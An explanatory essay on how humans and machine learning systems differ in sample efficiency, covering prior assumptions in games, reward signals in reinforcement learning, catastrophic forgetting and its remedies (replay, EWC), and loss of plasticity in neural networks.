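Two very general assumptions helped the players more than knowing what particular objects do. Players assumed that anything that stands out is worth investigating, and that things that look alike behave alike. Prior assumptions can also mislead people. In another small game, people went straight to a princess and missed rewards in the empty space around her, while a program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

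People finished a simpler game with about 3,000 key presses, or 6,500 when the researchers disguised it. A reinforcement learning program with a built-in reward for curiosity needed about 4 million for either version. The disguise therefore reduced the human advantage from about 1,300-fold to 600-fold. In the larger game, hiding all the object cues slowed people down elevenfold. If the slowdown were the same in the simpler game, people would need about 33,000 key presses, still 120 times fewer than the program. This extrapolation is rough and the program dates from 2017, but it suggests that visual cues explain only part of the human advantage.

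Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, approached the question from the other side and gave a program human-like assumptions. Their program, EMPA, takes for granted that a game consists of objects of various kinds, that things happen when objects touch, and that there are conditions for winning and losing. It looks for the set of rules $\theta$ that best explains what it has seen, using Bayes' rule,

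$$p(\theta \mid \text{states}, \text{actions}) \propto p(\text{states} \mid \theta, \text{actions})\; p(\theta).$$

With ten kinds of object, there are more than $3.6 \times 10^{37}$ possible sets of rules. If all were equally likely, about 125 perfectly chosen yes-or-no questions would identify the right one. EMPA chooses experiments that help it narrow down the possible rules. It brings together objects that it hasn't yet seen touch, and it plans long routes just to find out what happens.

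Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 simple games, scoring players as more efficient if they completed more levels in fewer steps. EMPA was within a factor of ten of human efficiency, above or below, on 79 games. An improved version of DQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. When the researchers replaced EMPA's planned experiments with random exploration, it failed badly in games where a player must do several things in the right order before getting any reward.

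But EMPA had two large advantages. The researchers gave it a list of objects and their positions, so it didn't have to interpret images. They also drew or adapted the games from a collection written in the same description language that EMPA uses for its guesses, so the right answer was always one of the guesses it could make. The experiment shows that suitable assumptions can be enough for human-like speed in a small world. Byrnes objected that it isn't evidence about deep learning, because EMPA isn't a deep learning system. That is fair, but if a standard method of inference can match people once it has the right priors, human speed in such games is weaker evidence for an unknown learning method.

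### Evolution and upbringing

Patel argues that the genome, at 3 gigabytes, is too small for evolution to have been humanity's pretraining. His figure allows one byte for each of about 3 billion DNA letters. There are only four letters, so two bits each are enough and the total is about 0.75 gigabytes, which makes his argument stronger. But people could still inherit priors, because assumptions could take up far less room than weights. EMPA's assumptions about objects, contact and goals, for example, fit into an ordinary computer program.

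Research on infants suggests that these assumptions are partly inherited and partly learned. Dubey and colleagues cite evidence that babies as young as two months expect objects to move as connected wholes, and that they begin to group things by similarity at three to five months. They can't reliably tell a cliff from a walkable step until about 18 months. The earlier an assumption appears in childhood, the more its loss slowed the adult players. Evolution could plausibly supply the earliest assumptions, or at least a strong tendency to learn them, but much of the rest must come from experience.

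Byrnes's proposed driving test allows for this by giving the program general experience before its 30 hours at the wheel. He said that if any known algorithm could pass, someone would already have used it, because that would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done. The post's author doubted that it would be easier, because the resulting network might need over a thousand times as much memory as a Tesla's computer has. The author gave a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged EfficientZero V2 could learn from about two years of varied driving to drive as well as a person.

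Two years of driving is less experience than a teenager's whole life but hundreds of times more than 30 hours of lessons. So even if the author is right, the enlarged program would show that a machine need not have more total experience than a person, but not that a general upbringing can make a new skill quick to learn, which is the test Byrnes proposed. Byrnes's argument from what companies have failed to do isn't conclusive either, since carmakers need a network that fits in a car, but nobody has built a counterexample.

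### One reward for a whole attempt

Language models start reinforcement learning with plenty of prior knowledge, yet they still practise far more than people do. Patel says that a student might do a textbook problem once or twice, while a model makes hundreds to thousands of attempts at each task. He gives no source for the number. The method he refers to, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model attempt the same task many times and compares the results. If attempt $i$ earns reward $r_i$, its score is

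$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}.$$

Training makes every token in an attempt more likely if the score is positive and less likely if it is negative. When all attempts succeed or all fail, the model has no difference to learn from.

Suppose the model in the accounts department closes the books for a month by making 400 entries, and an automatic check rewards it only if the final balance is right. One wrong entry makes the reward zero, and training then discourages the 399 correct entries along with the mistake. It takes many attempts for the correct entries to appear more often in successes than in failures, which is how training distinguishes them from mistakes. When a graduate makes the same mistake, the auditor explains in a note which entry was wrong and why.

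We can calculate how little a pass-or-fail reward reveals. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, the reward carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. That is one bit when half of all attempts succeed, 0.08 bits when one in a hundred does, and 0.011 bits when one in a thousand does. At one in a thousand, even 1,000 attempts have only a 63% chance of including a success. An attempt may run to many thousands of tokens, and the reward says at most one bit about all of them together.

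Pretraining gives the model the correct answer at every token. A network with random weights and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens that had to learn by trial and reward would need about 300,000 guesses for a 95% chance of picking the right next token at least once. This is why developers pretrain first and pay experts for worked examples, which raise the success rate enough for reinforcement learning to begin.

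Getting fewer bits from a reward is not always a disadvantage, because many of the bits in a worked example concern wording that doesn't affect whether the books balance. The reward depends only on the result. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel suggests that this is why reinforcement learning changes so few weights. Developers can also reward intermediate steps if they can check them reliably.

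### Tasks that a model can restart

When learning takes so many attempts, it matters how easily a model can repeat them. A developer who wants a model to add a missing feature to a program can copy the program a thousand times, let a thousand agents work at once, and run the same tests on every result. Mathematics problems are just as easy to repeat. Patel calls such tasks "grindable" and considers ease of repetition as important as having an answer that software can check.

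Patel's main example is computer use, in which a model operates websites and applications as a person would. Success is often easy to check, for example by seeing whether an order went through. Yet he judged that models had improved at this much more slowly than at coding or mathematics. One reason is that Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents practising the same purchase. Developers can build copies of shops and email programs, but when Patel wrote, this took a lot of manual work. He expected rapid progress once models could write faithful copies themselves.

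Patel bases his account on his impression of the field, not on test scores. He also mentions other possible causes, including that models see less high-quality visual material in pretraining and that an hour of video takes up about a million tokens of context. If models improved quickly from practice on copied websites, without better vision or longer contexts, that would support his explanation over the others.

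The current training method relies on repetition to identify which decisions mattered. Running a business is harder to repeat than an online purchase, because the result may take years and nobody can restart the same market a thousand times with one decision changed. Managers can still learn from a single attempt, but they have to work out which decision mattered from what they know about customers and competitors.

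Models might get around this by building their own simulations to practise in. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model received a game's rules and some sample play, then wrote a program that simulated the game. In Connect Four, a standard search method that used the program to choose moves won 29 games to 1 against the same language model playing directly. The paper's experiments cost about $2 in total.

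Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, gave coding agents the source code of simulated games and control tasks. The agents, including OpenAI's Codex running GPT-6 Astra, wrote programs that matched or beat conventional reinforcement learning with far fewer trial runs. They could read the rules that the reinforcement learning programs had to discover, so this isn't a like-for-like comparison of sample efficiency. The result suggests that a model could avoid much trial and error in office work where a company's procedures are written down in full. A model might be able to build a useful simulation of lease bookings from the accounting manual, but the manual contains little about which customers will pay late, so the model would still have to learn that from the company's own limited records.

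## Writing new facts into a model one at a time

In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small neural network to add one to a number. Once it had all 17 sums right, from 1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and from 1 + 2 to 1 + 9, they trained it on the equivalent sums with a two and kept testing it on the first set. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that within five rounds of the new training, correct answers to the old sums fell from 100% to 20%. After five more rounds the figure was 1%, and after 15 rounds the network got none of them right.

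McCloskey and Cohen also gave a network a memory test that Barnes and Underwood had given to people in 1959. The volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) compared the results in *Why there are complementary learning systems in the hippocampus and neocortex*. People forgot the first list gradually and could still recall more than half of it once their learning of the second had levelled off. The network lost nearly all of the first list before it gave a single correct answer from the second. When McCloskey and Cohen mixed the two lists in training, the network learned both.

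The comparison is a little unfair to the network, which started with random weights, while the volunteers had known their language for years. French cites work by McRae and Hetherington in which the interference disappeared if the network first trained on random samples from the same, highly regular subject. Some animals also show this interference. French describes rats that learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8 seconds, and then after 40 again. They were no quicker to learn the 40-second delay the second time. Rats that had learned both delays together could switch between them quickly.

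### What people remember after a month and after fifty years

A survey called *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes humans as "excellent continual learners" who add new skills without compromising old ones. That is fair beside the 1989 network, but people forget a great deal. Around 1880 Hermann Ebbinghaus learned lists of nonsense syllables by heart and relearned them after a delay. He measured what was left by the time he saved:

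$$\text{savings} = \frac{\text{time to learn} - \text{time to relearn}}{\text{time to learn}}.$$

Savings of 100% mean that nothing has been forgotten, and savings of 0% mean that relearning takes as long as the original learning did. In *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve*, Murre and Dros (2015) repeated the experiment with Dros as the only subject. They compared his results with those of Ebbinghaus and those of Mack and Seitz, the two subjects of an earlier German replication.

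| Delay | Ebbinghaus | Mack | Seitz | Dros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 58% | 54% | 44% | 47% |
| 1 hour | 44% | 43% | 33% | 37% |
| 1 day | 34% | 32% | 27% | 32% |
| 6 days | 25% | 31% | 21% | 17% |
| 31 days | 21% | 26% | 20% | 4% |

All four lost about half or more within the first hour and much less in the weeks that followed. Dros's last figure is probably too low, because he learned all his 31-day lists at the start of the project, when learning took him less time. Correcting for that raises it to about 14%.

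Nonsense syllables learned in one sitting are especially hard to retain. In *Semantic memory content in permastore*, Bahrick (1984) tested 733 people up to 50 years after they had studied Spanish at school. Their knowledge declined for three to six years, then held steady for up to 30 years before a final decline. Most had hardly used their Spanish since, so practice doesn't explain the plateau. How much they retained depended mainly on how far they had taken the subject and on their grades. Spacing out study also helps. Among 35 people who had learned and relearned 50 English–Spanish word pairs, recall eight years later ranged from 0% to 23%, and was best for words that had been easy to learn and that people had relearned at 30-day intervals.

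The graduate in the accounts department will therefore probably forget most of a rule they saw once in January, but may remember for decades the rules they practised for months. Learning a new rule in April will not normally make them forget the old ones overnight.

### Why learning one fact changes another

Two weights are enough to show why a network can lose an old fact so suddenly. Suppose a network multiplies each of two inputs by a weight and adds the results, so that its answer is $y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to the error and to that weight's own input,

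$$\Delta w_i = \eta\,(t - y)\,x_i,$$

where $t$ is the correct answer and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

Fact A is the input (1, 1) with the answer 1. Both weights start at 0 and both inputs are 1, so the weights rise together until each is 0.5. Fact B is the input (1, 0) with the answer 0, but the network's answer is now 0.5. Because the second input is 0, training can correct this only by lowering the first weight.

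| Stage | Weights | Answer to A (should be 1) | Answer to B (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| After training on A | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 |
| After training on B alone | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
| After training on A and B together | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |

The network can store both facts, since the weights (0, 1) satisfy both, and joint training reaches those weights. It loses half of A because of the order of training. While B is the only example, damage to A doesn't add to the error, so training does nothing to prevent it.

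The formula also gives the size of the damage. One step on B changes the answer to A by

$$\eta\,(t_B - y_B)\,(x_A \cdot x_B),$$

where the last factor measures how much the two inputs overlap. Here it is $1 \times 1 + 1 \times 0 = 1$. If B's input had been (1, −1), the overlap would have been zero, and training on B would have left the answer to A alone.

Many early remedies therefore tried to reduce the overlap between a network's internal patterns. But McClelland and colleagues point out that generalisation depends on this overlap. A network that knows about robins and canaries can answer questions about a sparrow because it represents all three in similar ways. If it stored them separately, learning about one bird would no longer damage its knowledge of the others, but it would have to learn every fact about sparrows from scratch.

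### Twenty invented facts

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) ran a modern version of the 1989 experiment on Qwen3, a family of open language models. They mainly used a model with 4 billion weights. They invented facts, such as that a metal called zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. For each fact, they trained a small set of extra weights, merged it into the model, and moved on to the next fact without returning to earlier ones.

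They compared two kinds of training material. One repeated the same statement in two fixed formats. The other had 24 different examples per fact, including rewordings, questions with answers, practical consequences and contrasts with what is normally true. They then tested the model on questions that hadn't appeared in training. Some required it to state the fact, and others to use it, for example to work out whether a zorvathine container would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Strict scoring accepted only the right conclusion. Lenient scoring also accepted an answer that stated the fact but missed the point of the question.

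Right after a model learned a single fact from repeated statements, its lenient score was 26–28 percentage points above its strict score. It could recite the fact but often couldn't use it. When a model learned from varied examples, the difference was only 3–4 points.

After the twentieth fact, the model trained on repeated statements correctly answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen under strict scoring, compared with 46% for the model trained on varied examples. On a second set of invented facts, the two models scored 2.9% and 36.8%, respectively. Three forms of self-distillation, in which a copy of the model with the fact in its context acts as the teacher, scored between 13% and 31%.

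O'Neill and colleagues taught models one fact and then ten more, using either repeated statements or varied examples at each stage. Accuracy on the first fact ended at 8–9% when the later facts came as repeated statements, and at 44–48% when they came as varied examples. The style used for the first fact made no clear difference. In the accounts department, teaching the model January's repair rule through varied examples would therefore do little to protect it if the developers later taught April's lease rule by repeating a single sentence.

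It is less clear why varied examples do less damage. Training on one repeated sentence changed the weights more than the same number of steps on varied examples, so part of the advantage may come from smaller changes. The researchers also forced each new set of extra weights to respond to different input directions from the earlier sets. This cut the overlap between sets by more than half, but accuracy on the questions that required using a fact rose only from 44.4% to 46.7%. Because the overlap was already below 1%, this is only weak evidence against overlap as the cause.

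Even with the better method, teaching the model twenty facts through varied examples lowered its score on a mixed test of mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions from 81.0% to 62.3%. The model could still answer 77.4% of the harder questions when the researchers put the relevant fact back into the prompt. For these twenty facts, a note in the prompt would have worked better than training and left the model's other abilities intact. This was a severe test of the method, though, because most of the facts contradicted what the model already knew.

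### Facts that are hidden and facts that are gone

A model that can't answer questions about a fact may still contain traces of it. O'Neill and colleagues measured the probability the model gave to a plain statement of each fact, using a logarithmic scale on which 0 was the value in the original model and 1 the value just after training. Across three runs with repeated statements, the model ended up failing every question about a fact in 54 cases, yet the median in those cases was still 0.69. Of the model's wrong answers, 69% contained material from a fact it had learned later. The researchers acknowledge that a higher probability for one sentence doesn't prove that the fact is recoverable, but together these results suggest that newer facts were interfering with older ones that had partly survived.

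In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on two sets of made-up biographies, then on new people whose details resembled only those in the second set. Recall of the first set collapsed, partly recovered while the model was still training only on the new people, and then began a slow, permanent decline.

Their explanation extends the two-weight example. Each training step on a new fact shifts the model's internal representation of an old one in proportion to the overlap between them. All the biographies have something in common, so part of the shift is the same for every fact. This shared part pushes all answers towards those that are frequent among the new people. These answers then outrank the old ones, although the model's representations still distinguish one old fact from another.

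The network also rescales its internal numbers to a fixed overall size, so a large shared shift shrinks the part that is specific to each person. Once the model has learned the new people individually, the shift interferes with them too, and further training removes it. But changes specific to single facts keep building up and cause the lasting loss. When Palit and colleagues removed a single direction from each weight update in a pretrained language model, the old facts came back. Training repeatedly on one sentence could produce a similar shift, which would fit the Qwen3 model's tendency to answer with later facts.

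Other forgetting is harder to undo. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) traces much of it to the weights that convert a model's internal state into a probability for each token. If a token never appears in the new text, every training step pushes its probability down, and Adam, the standard training algorithm, magnifies these small pushes into full-sized changes. Preventing this during training removed 39–68% of the forgetting in seven stable tests, on models with up to 12 billion weights. Repairing the same weights afterwards recovered less than 5%.

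### Replay

The oldest remedy is to keep old examples in the training data. In the two-weight network, training on A and then B a second time raises the final answer to A from 0.5 to 0.75. Another round brings it to 0.875, and each round halves the remaining error.

McClelland and colleagues took a network trained on facts about plants and animals and taught it that penguins are birds that swim and can't fly. When they trained it only on penguins, it learned quickly but began to treat other animals as if they swam and couldn't fly either. When they mixed the penguins in with the other examples, it learned much more slowly, with little damage to its earlier knowledge. They proposed that the brain does something similar, with the hippocampus storing new memories quickly and the neocortex absorbing them gradually.

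Anyone who wants to do this with a language model may not have the original training text, which developers rarely publish. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, had the model write its own replay text before the new training began. They then minimised

$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda L_{\text{replay}},$$

where $L_{\text{new}}$ is the usual loss on the new material and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the old material gets. In the version that worked best, $L_{\text{replay}}$ measures how far the model's predictions on the replay text have moved from those of a frozen copy.

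A tiny model that learned four tasks with digits in a row, such as adding and sorting, lost each old task completely when it trained on the next. With self-written replay, it lost none of them. The researchers also trained a Llama model with a billion weights to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. To get replay text, they gave the model only the marker that opens a document, and it produced articles and code much like its pretraining data. Replaying this text almost entirely prevented losses on three tests of science and general knowledge. Text from another developer's collection worked equally well with the frozen-copy method, but ordinary next-token training on that text made the forgetting worse.

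Replay can't add capacity to a model that has none to spare. Marek and colleagues pretrained models with 6 million weights on English and Spanish, some on 20 tokens per weight and some on 17,000, and then trained them on more Spanish. The lightly trained models improved their Spanish without losing English, while the heavily trained ones could improve only by getting worse at English. This matters for small models that are cheap to run, because developers train some of them on as many as 60,000 tokens per weight.

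A lower learning rate also reduces forgetting but requires proportionally more training steps. With replay, the researchers could train models fast with little forgetting. Most of their models had fewer than 50 million weights and learned only one new task, so the experiments provide little evidence about long series of tasks, over which a network may also lose its ability to learn.

In *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026) tested self-written replay on Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion weights. They trained the largest to recognise the stance of Chinese texts. Without replay, its accuracy on four unrelated tests fell by an average of 4.3 points. With replay, it rose by 1.1 points, even though the replay text didn't come from those tests. The model learned the new task about equally well with and without replay.

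That replay was added on top of the new examples. In another experiment, Cho and colleagues fixed the total at 256 examples, 59 of them replayed. The largest loss on any of the four tests shrank from 1.6 to 0.7 points, but the gain on the new task, medical exam questions, fell from 1.2 to 0.5 points. They also show that averages can hide forgetting. After one update, average accuracy had barely changed, but the model got 3.6% of the questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and newly answered about as many others correctly.

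### Elastic weight consolidation

Elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, does without old examples during later training. Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced it in 2017. It estimates how much each weight matters to what the network already knows, and then makes important weights harder to change. *When to Review* (2026) gives the loss as

$$L_{\text{EWC}} = L_{\text{new}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,d_i^2.$$

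Here $d_i$ is the distance that weight $i$ has moved since the old training ended, and $\lambda$ sets the overall strength of the penalty. $F_i$ is the weight's importance, called its Fisher information:

$$F_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial \theta_i}\log p(y \mid x, \theta)\right)^2\right].$$

The penalty works like a spring that pulls each weight back towards its old value. The spring is stiffer for weights where a small change would strongly affect the probabilities the network gives to its answers.

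In the two-weight network, both weights matter equally to fact A, so $F$ is 1 for each. With $\lambda = 1$ and half the squared error as the loss, training on B under this penalty ends at the weights (0.25, 0.5). The answer to A is then 0.75 and the answer to B is 0.25, so both are wrong. A larger $\lambda$ reduces the error on A but increases the error on B by the same amount, so the two errors always add up to 0.5.

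EWC misses the perfect solution because it penalizes changes to each weight separately. Lowering the first weight would not harm A if the second rose by the same amount, but EWC penalizes both changes. The full Fisher matrix has an entry for every pair of weights and would lead to (0, 1), but for a model with 4 billion weights it would have 16 billion billion entries. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that researchers often keep only the diagonal, which has one number per weight.

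Even that version must store the old value and the importance of every weight, or 8 billion extra numbers for the same model. In the original method, the amount of stored data grows with every task, according to *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), though keeping a running total holds it constant. Estimating importance also takes computing time. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) avoids most of that time by reusing records the training algorithm already keeps, and its results were slightly better than the standard estimate's in three tests.

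Estimates that take less computation don't solve EWC's deeper problems. *NORACL* (2026) reproduces the original derivation, which shows that a fixed-size network can store a smaller share of each new task as tasks accumulate. *From Weights to Features* (2026) adds that a single weight in a language model contributes to many concepts, so protecting it for one also restricts the others. EWC can also appear to prevent forgetting only because the model has learned less of the new task.

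### Robots that practised before

Researchers have tested both remedies on large robot models. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) examines models that turn camera images and instructions in everyday language into movements. Two of them, Pi0 and GR00T N1.5, had already trained on large collections of images, text and robot demonstrations. The researchers taught them sets of ten simulated tasks, one after another. The table shows how many percentage points a model's success rate on a task fell, on average, after it had learned later ones. A negative number means that the rate rose.

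| Model and tasks | New task only | EWC | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pi0, handling different objects | 70 | 61 | −1 |
| Pi0, more varied tasks | 56 | 54 | −7 |
| GR00T, handling different objects | 75 | 77 | 0 |
| GR00T, more varied tasks | 76 | 73 | 8 |

EWC barely helped, while replaying about 20% of the old demonstrations almost eliminated forgetting. Pretraining alone gave little protection, since both models lost most of their old skills when they trained only on the new task, but it reduced the amount of replay they needed. With 2% of the old data, the pretrained models lost 10–20 points, while smaller models trained from scratch lost 40–50. With 0.2%, all of them forgot nearly everything.

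The researchers also trained a model with Pi0's design from scratch. With 20% replay, it forgot no more than the pretrained versions did, but it succeeded in only 66% of attempts, compared with their 86–90%. A model can therefore have a low forgetting score without having learned the tasks well.

To measure how much of the lost skills remained, they retrained the models on old tasks and counted the training steps, much as Ebbinghaus had timed his own relearning. Pi0 regained its best performance in 6–11% of the original training steps, a savings of about 90%. A smaller model without pretraining needed more steps than it had the first time on three of the four task sets. Some of Pi0's speed may come from practicing similar tasks in between. Relearning also requires the original demonstrations, and someone has to notice that the robot has lost the skill.

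## Networks that lose the ability to learn

Pi0 could quickly relearn the tasks it had forgotten. A network can also get worse at learning new things, even when it still has all its old examples to study. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. In the accounts department, a model with this problem would learn less from thirty worked examples in its tenth year than in its first.

Around 2000, psychologists saw small neural networks lose the ability to learn. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) showed this systematically in modern networks, using series of tasks long enough to reveal a slow decline.

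### Thousands of pairs of pictures

Their main test used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each task was to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses, and the 1,000 kinds they used allow about half a million pairs. The researchers trained a network on 600 pictures of each kind, going through them 250 times, then tested it on 200 new pictures before moving on to another pair. The network kept its weights from task to task, except those leading into its two output units, which the researchers reset. Later pairs are no harder on average than early ones, so a falling score means the network is learning less well.

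Networks scored up to 88% on the early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did little better than a linear network, which has no hidden layers, and some did worse. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, gives the example of a fall from 89% to 77%, where guessing would score 50%. The learning rate affected when the decline began, but none of the rates tested prevented it.

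A second test started with five kinds of picture and added five more at a time, up to 100. The network kept training on all the earlier pictures, so forgetting couldn't explain a decline. Dohare and colleagues compared it with a new network trained from scratch on the same pictures. Earlier training helped at first, but after 40 kinds it hurt accuracy, and by 100 the original network was 5% less accurate than the new one.

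They also trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk by trial and reward, and changed the friction of the floor every 2 million time steps. With PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, the robot walked well until the first change and then did worse and worse. The robot also failed when the friction stayed the same. Its rewards rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed every attempt. A robot's data changes as its behaviour changes, so it can face a long series of new learning problems even in a world that stays the same.

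### What changes inside the network

Dohare and colleagues found three changes that accompanied the decline. Many units became inactive. In a common design, a unit with incoming weights $w$ and inputs $x$ produces

$$h = \max(0,\; w \cdot x + b),$$

where $b$ is an adjustable constant. If training makes the sum negative for every input, the unit always produces zero. Small changes to its weights then have no effect on the error, so training has no reason to change them, and the unit can stay inactive indefinitely.

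The weights also grew. A training step of a given size changes a large weight by a smaller proportion, which may be one reason learning slows. And the units became more alike. A hundred units that all respond to the same feature give the next layer little more information than one would. The researchers measured roughly how many distinct patterns account for 99% of a layer's activity, and that number fell.

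Random starting weights give a new network a wide variety of units. Ordinary training gradually reduces this variety and does nothing to restore it.

### Continual backpropagation

Backpropagation is the standard way to calculate how each weight contributed to an error. Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps that calculation and adds a slow turnover of units:

1. The network makes a prediction, and ordinary training adjusts its weights.
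2. The algorithm updates a usefulness score $u$ for each hidden unit,
$$u \leftarrow 0.99\,u + 0.01\,|h|\sum_k |w_k|,$$
where $h$ is the unit's output and the $w_k$ are its outgoing weights. A unit scores highly if it is active and later units give its output a lot of weight.
3. Units that have existed for more than a set number of updates become eligible for replacement. The number was 100 in the test with pairs and 1,000 in the test with 100 kinds of picture.
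4. At long intervals, the algorithm replaces the eligible unit with the lowest score. In a layer of 512 units, the researchers replaced about one every 200 updates.
5. The replacement gets random incoming weights, like those of a new network, and outgoing weights of zero. It therefore doesn't affect the network's answers until training finds a use for it. Its score also starts at zero, so without the waiting period in step 3 the algorithm might replace it again immediately.

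This method did best on the pairs of pictures and eliminated the loss of plasticity in the test with 100 kinds. The robot also needed a little weight decay, which pulls the network's weights towards zero and which Kim and colleagues strengthened when text was scarce. With both the method and weight decay, the robot kept improving throughout 50 million steps at constant friction.

Dohare and colleagues conclude that lasting plasticity requires a random component. Their results on pairs of pictures don't support this, because weight decay alone kept the network improving for at least 5,000 tasks. The test with 100 kinds of pictures is better evidence, since that network already used weight decay and still declined. In the robot test, weight decay alone made the network's weights so small that the robot couldn't settle on a good way of walking.

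Continual backpropagation doesn't prevent forgetting, and these experiments didn't test whether it does. In one, the researchers never returned to old pairs, and in the other, the network kept studying the old pictures. The usefulness score mostly reflects the last few hundred updates, so a unit that an accounting model needed only for the year-end closing could have a low score by April, and the algorithm might replace it.

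### Signs of the same decline in language models

Most of these tests used small networks and changed tasks abruptly. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, suspected that the abrupt changes were partly causing the loss of plasticity. They trained a network to memorise random labels for pictures, then gave it new labels for the same pictures. When the labels changed all at once, its accuracy fell from 100% to chance within 50 tasks. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect for most of the test when they blended each set of labels into the next in 50 small steps. A very small language model also kept its plasticity when they gradually mixed examples from the next task into the current one. They conclude that the usual tests may exaggerate the problem, because real environments seldom change completely all at once.

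Gradual change doesn't remove the problem entirely. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on eight languages in rotation, switching every 5 billion tokens. After each full rotation, they trained a copy of each model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese and measured how quickly its loss fell. Every model, from 5 million to 314 million weights, eventually became slower to learn Vietnamese. The smallest declined after the first rotation, while one with 83 million weights improved until the seventh. Three of the smaller models also declined when they trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages. The one with 27 million weights fell below its starting level after 475 billion tokens of the mixture, compared with 320 billion when the languages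 alternated.

The researchers estimated when decline begins as

$$T = 1.3 \times 10^{-5}\,P^{0.8269},$$

where $P$ is the number of weights, leaving out those that represent the vocabulary, and $T$ is the number of 5-billion-token blocks. Doubling the network therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. The formula predicts that a model with 1 billion weights would start to decline after 1.8 trillion tokens, and one with 7 billion after 9 trillion. For the 5 trillion weights that Patel guesses a frontier model has, it gives about 2,000 trillion tokens, more than his estimate of what such models train on. That is an extrapolation to a network 16,000 times larger than any they tested, so it is only a hint that frontier models may finish pretraining before this kind of decline begins.

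The effect was also small, and differences between the languages often hid it. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues call the effect a fundamental and extremely general property of training, which is a strong conclusion from models of this size. They also could not find a single cause. In one model, more than 95% of the units in one layer became nearly inactive, but the model with 12 million weights kept declining with no further increase in inactive units.

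Results from a larger model give some support to their formula. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights. After fine-tuning to follow instructions, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did over 2% worse on several tests than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. But the paper attributes this to the weights becoming more sensitive to any change. If so, fine-tuning may damage the model's existing abilities, which is closer to forgetting than to an inability to learn.

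Further training of an already pretrained model can slow later learning much sooner. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, trained language models on about 100 million tokens of medical research. The longer this training lasted, the more slowly the models then learned mathematics, programming and general question answering, while they learned more medical text as easily as before. The researchers trace part of the problem to the output layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for each token. Error signals from the output have to pass back through this layer to reach the rest of the network. For an error signal $g$ and output weights $W$, the share that gets through is

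$$R = \frac{\|W^{\top} g\|^2}{\|g\|^2}.$$

$R$ fell for the unrelated subjects but not for medicine. When Ren and colleagues restored the original output layer, the models regained part of their ability to learn, and the models whose $R$ had fallen furthest generally gained most. Some of the slowdown may still be ordinary forgetting. A model that has forgotten some mathematics starts a mathematics course further behind, and restoring the original output layer may also bring back some of that knowledge.

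Replacing units may not be the best remedy for transformers. *Vision Transformers that Never Stop Learning* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) found that resetting weights failed to restore plasticity in transformers that process images, while controlling the training updates worked better. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) found that stronger weight decay in pretraining helps language models gain more from fine-tuning, even when it makes them perform worse before fine-tuning. Replay may help with plasticity as well as forgetting. In several small tests in *Experience Replay Addresses Loss of Plasticity in Continual Learning* (Wang, Chandra and Zhang, 2025), the loss of plasticity disappeared when a transformer processed stored examples along with new ones.

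### The big world hypothesis

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who worked on the 2024 experiments, thinks a mind has to keep learning for as long as it is in use. In July 2026 he and his former student Khurram Javed left the AI company Keen Technologies to found Oak Lab, as BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* reported. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, Sutton considers current deep learning "weak and inefficient" and thinks it needs fundamentally new ideas.

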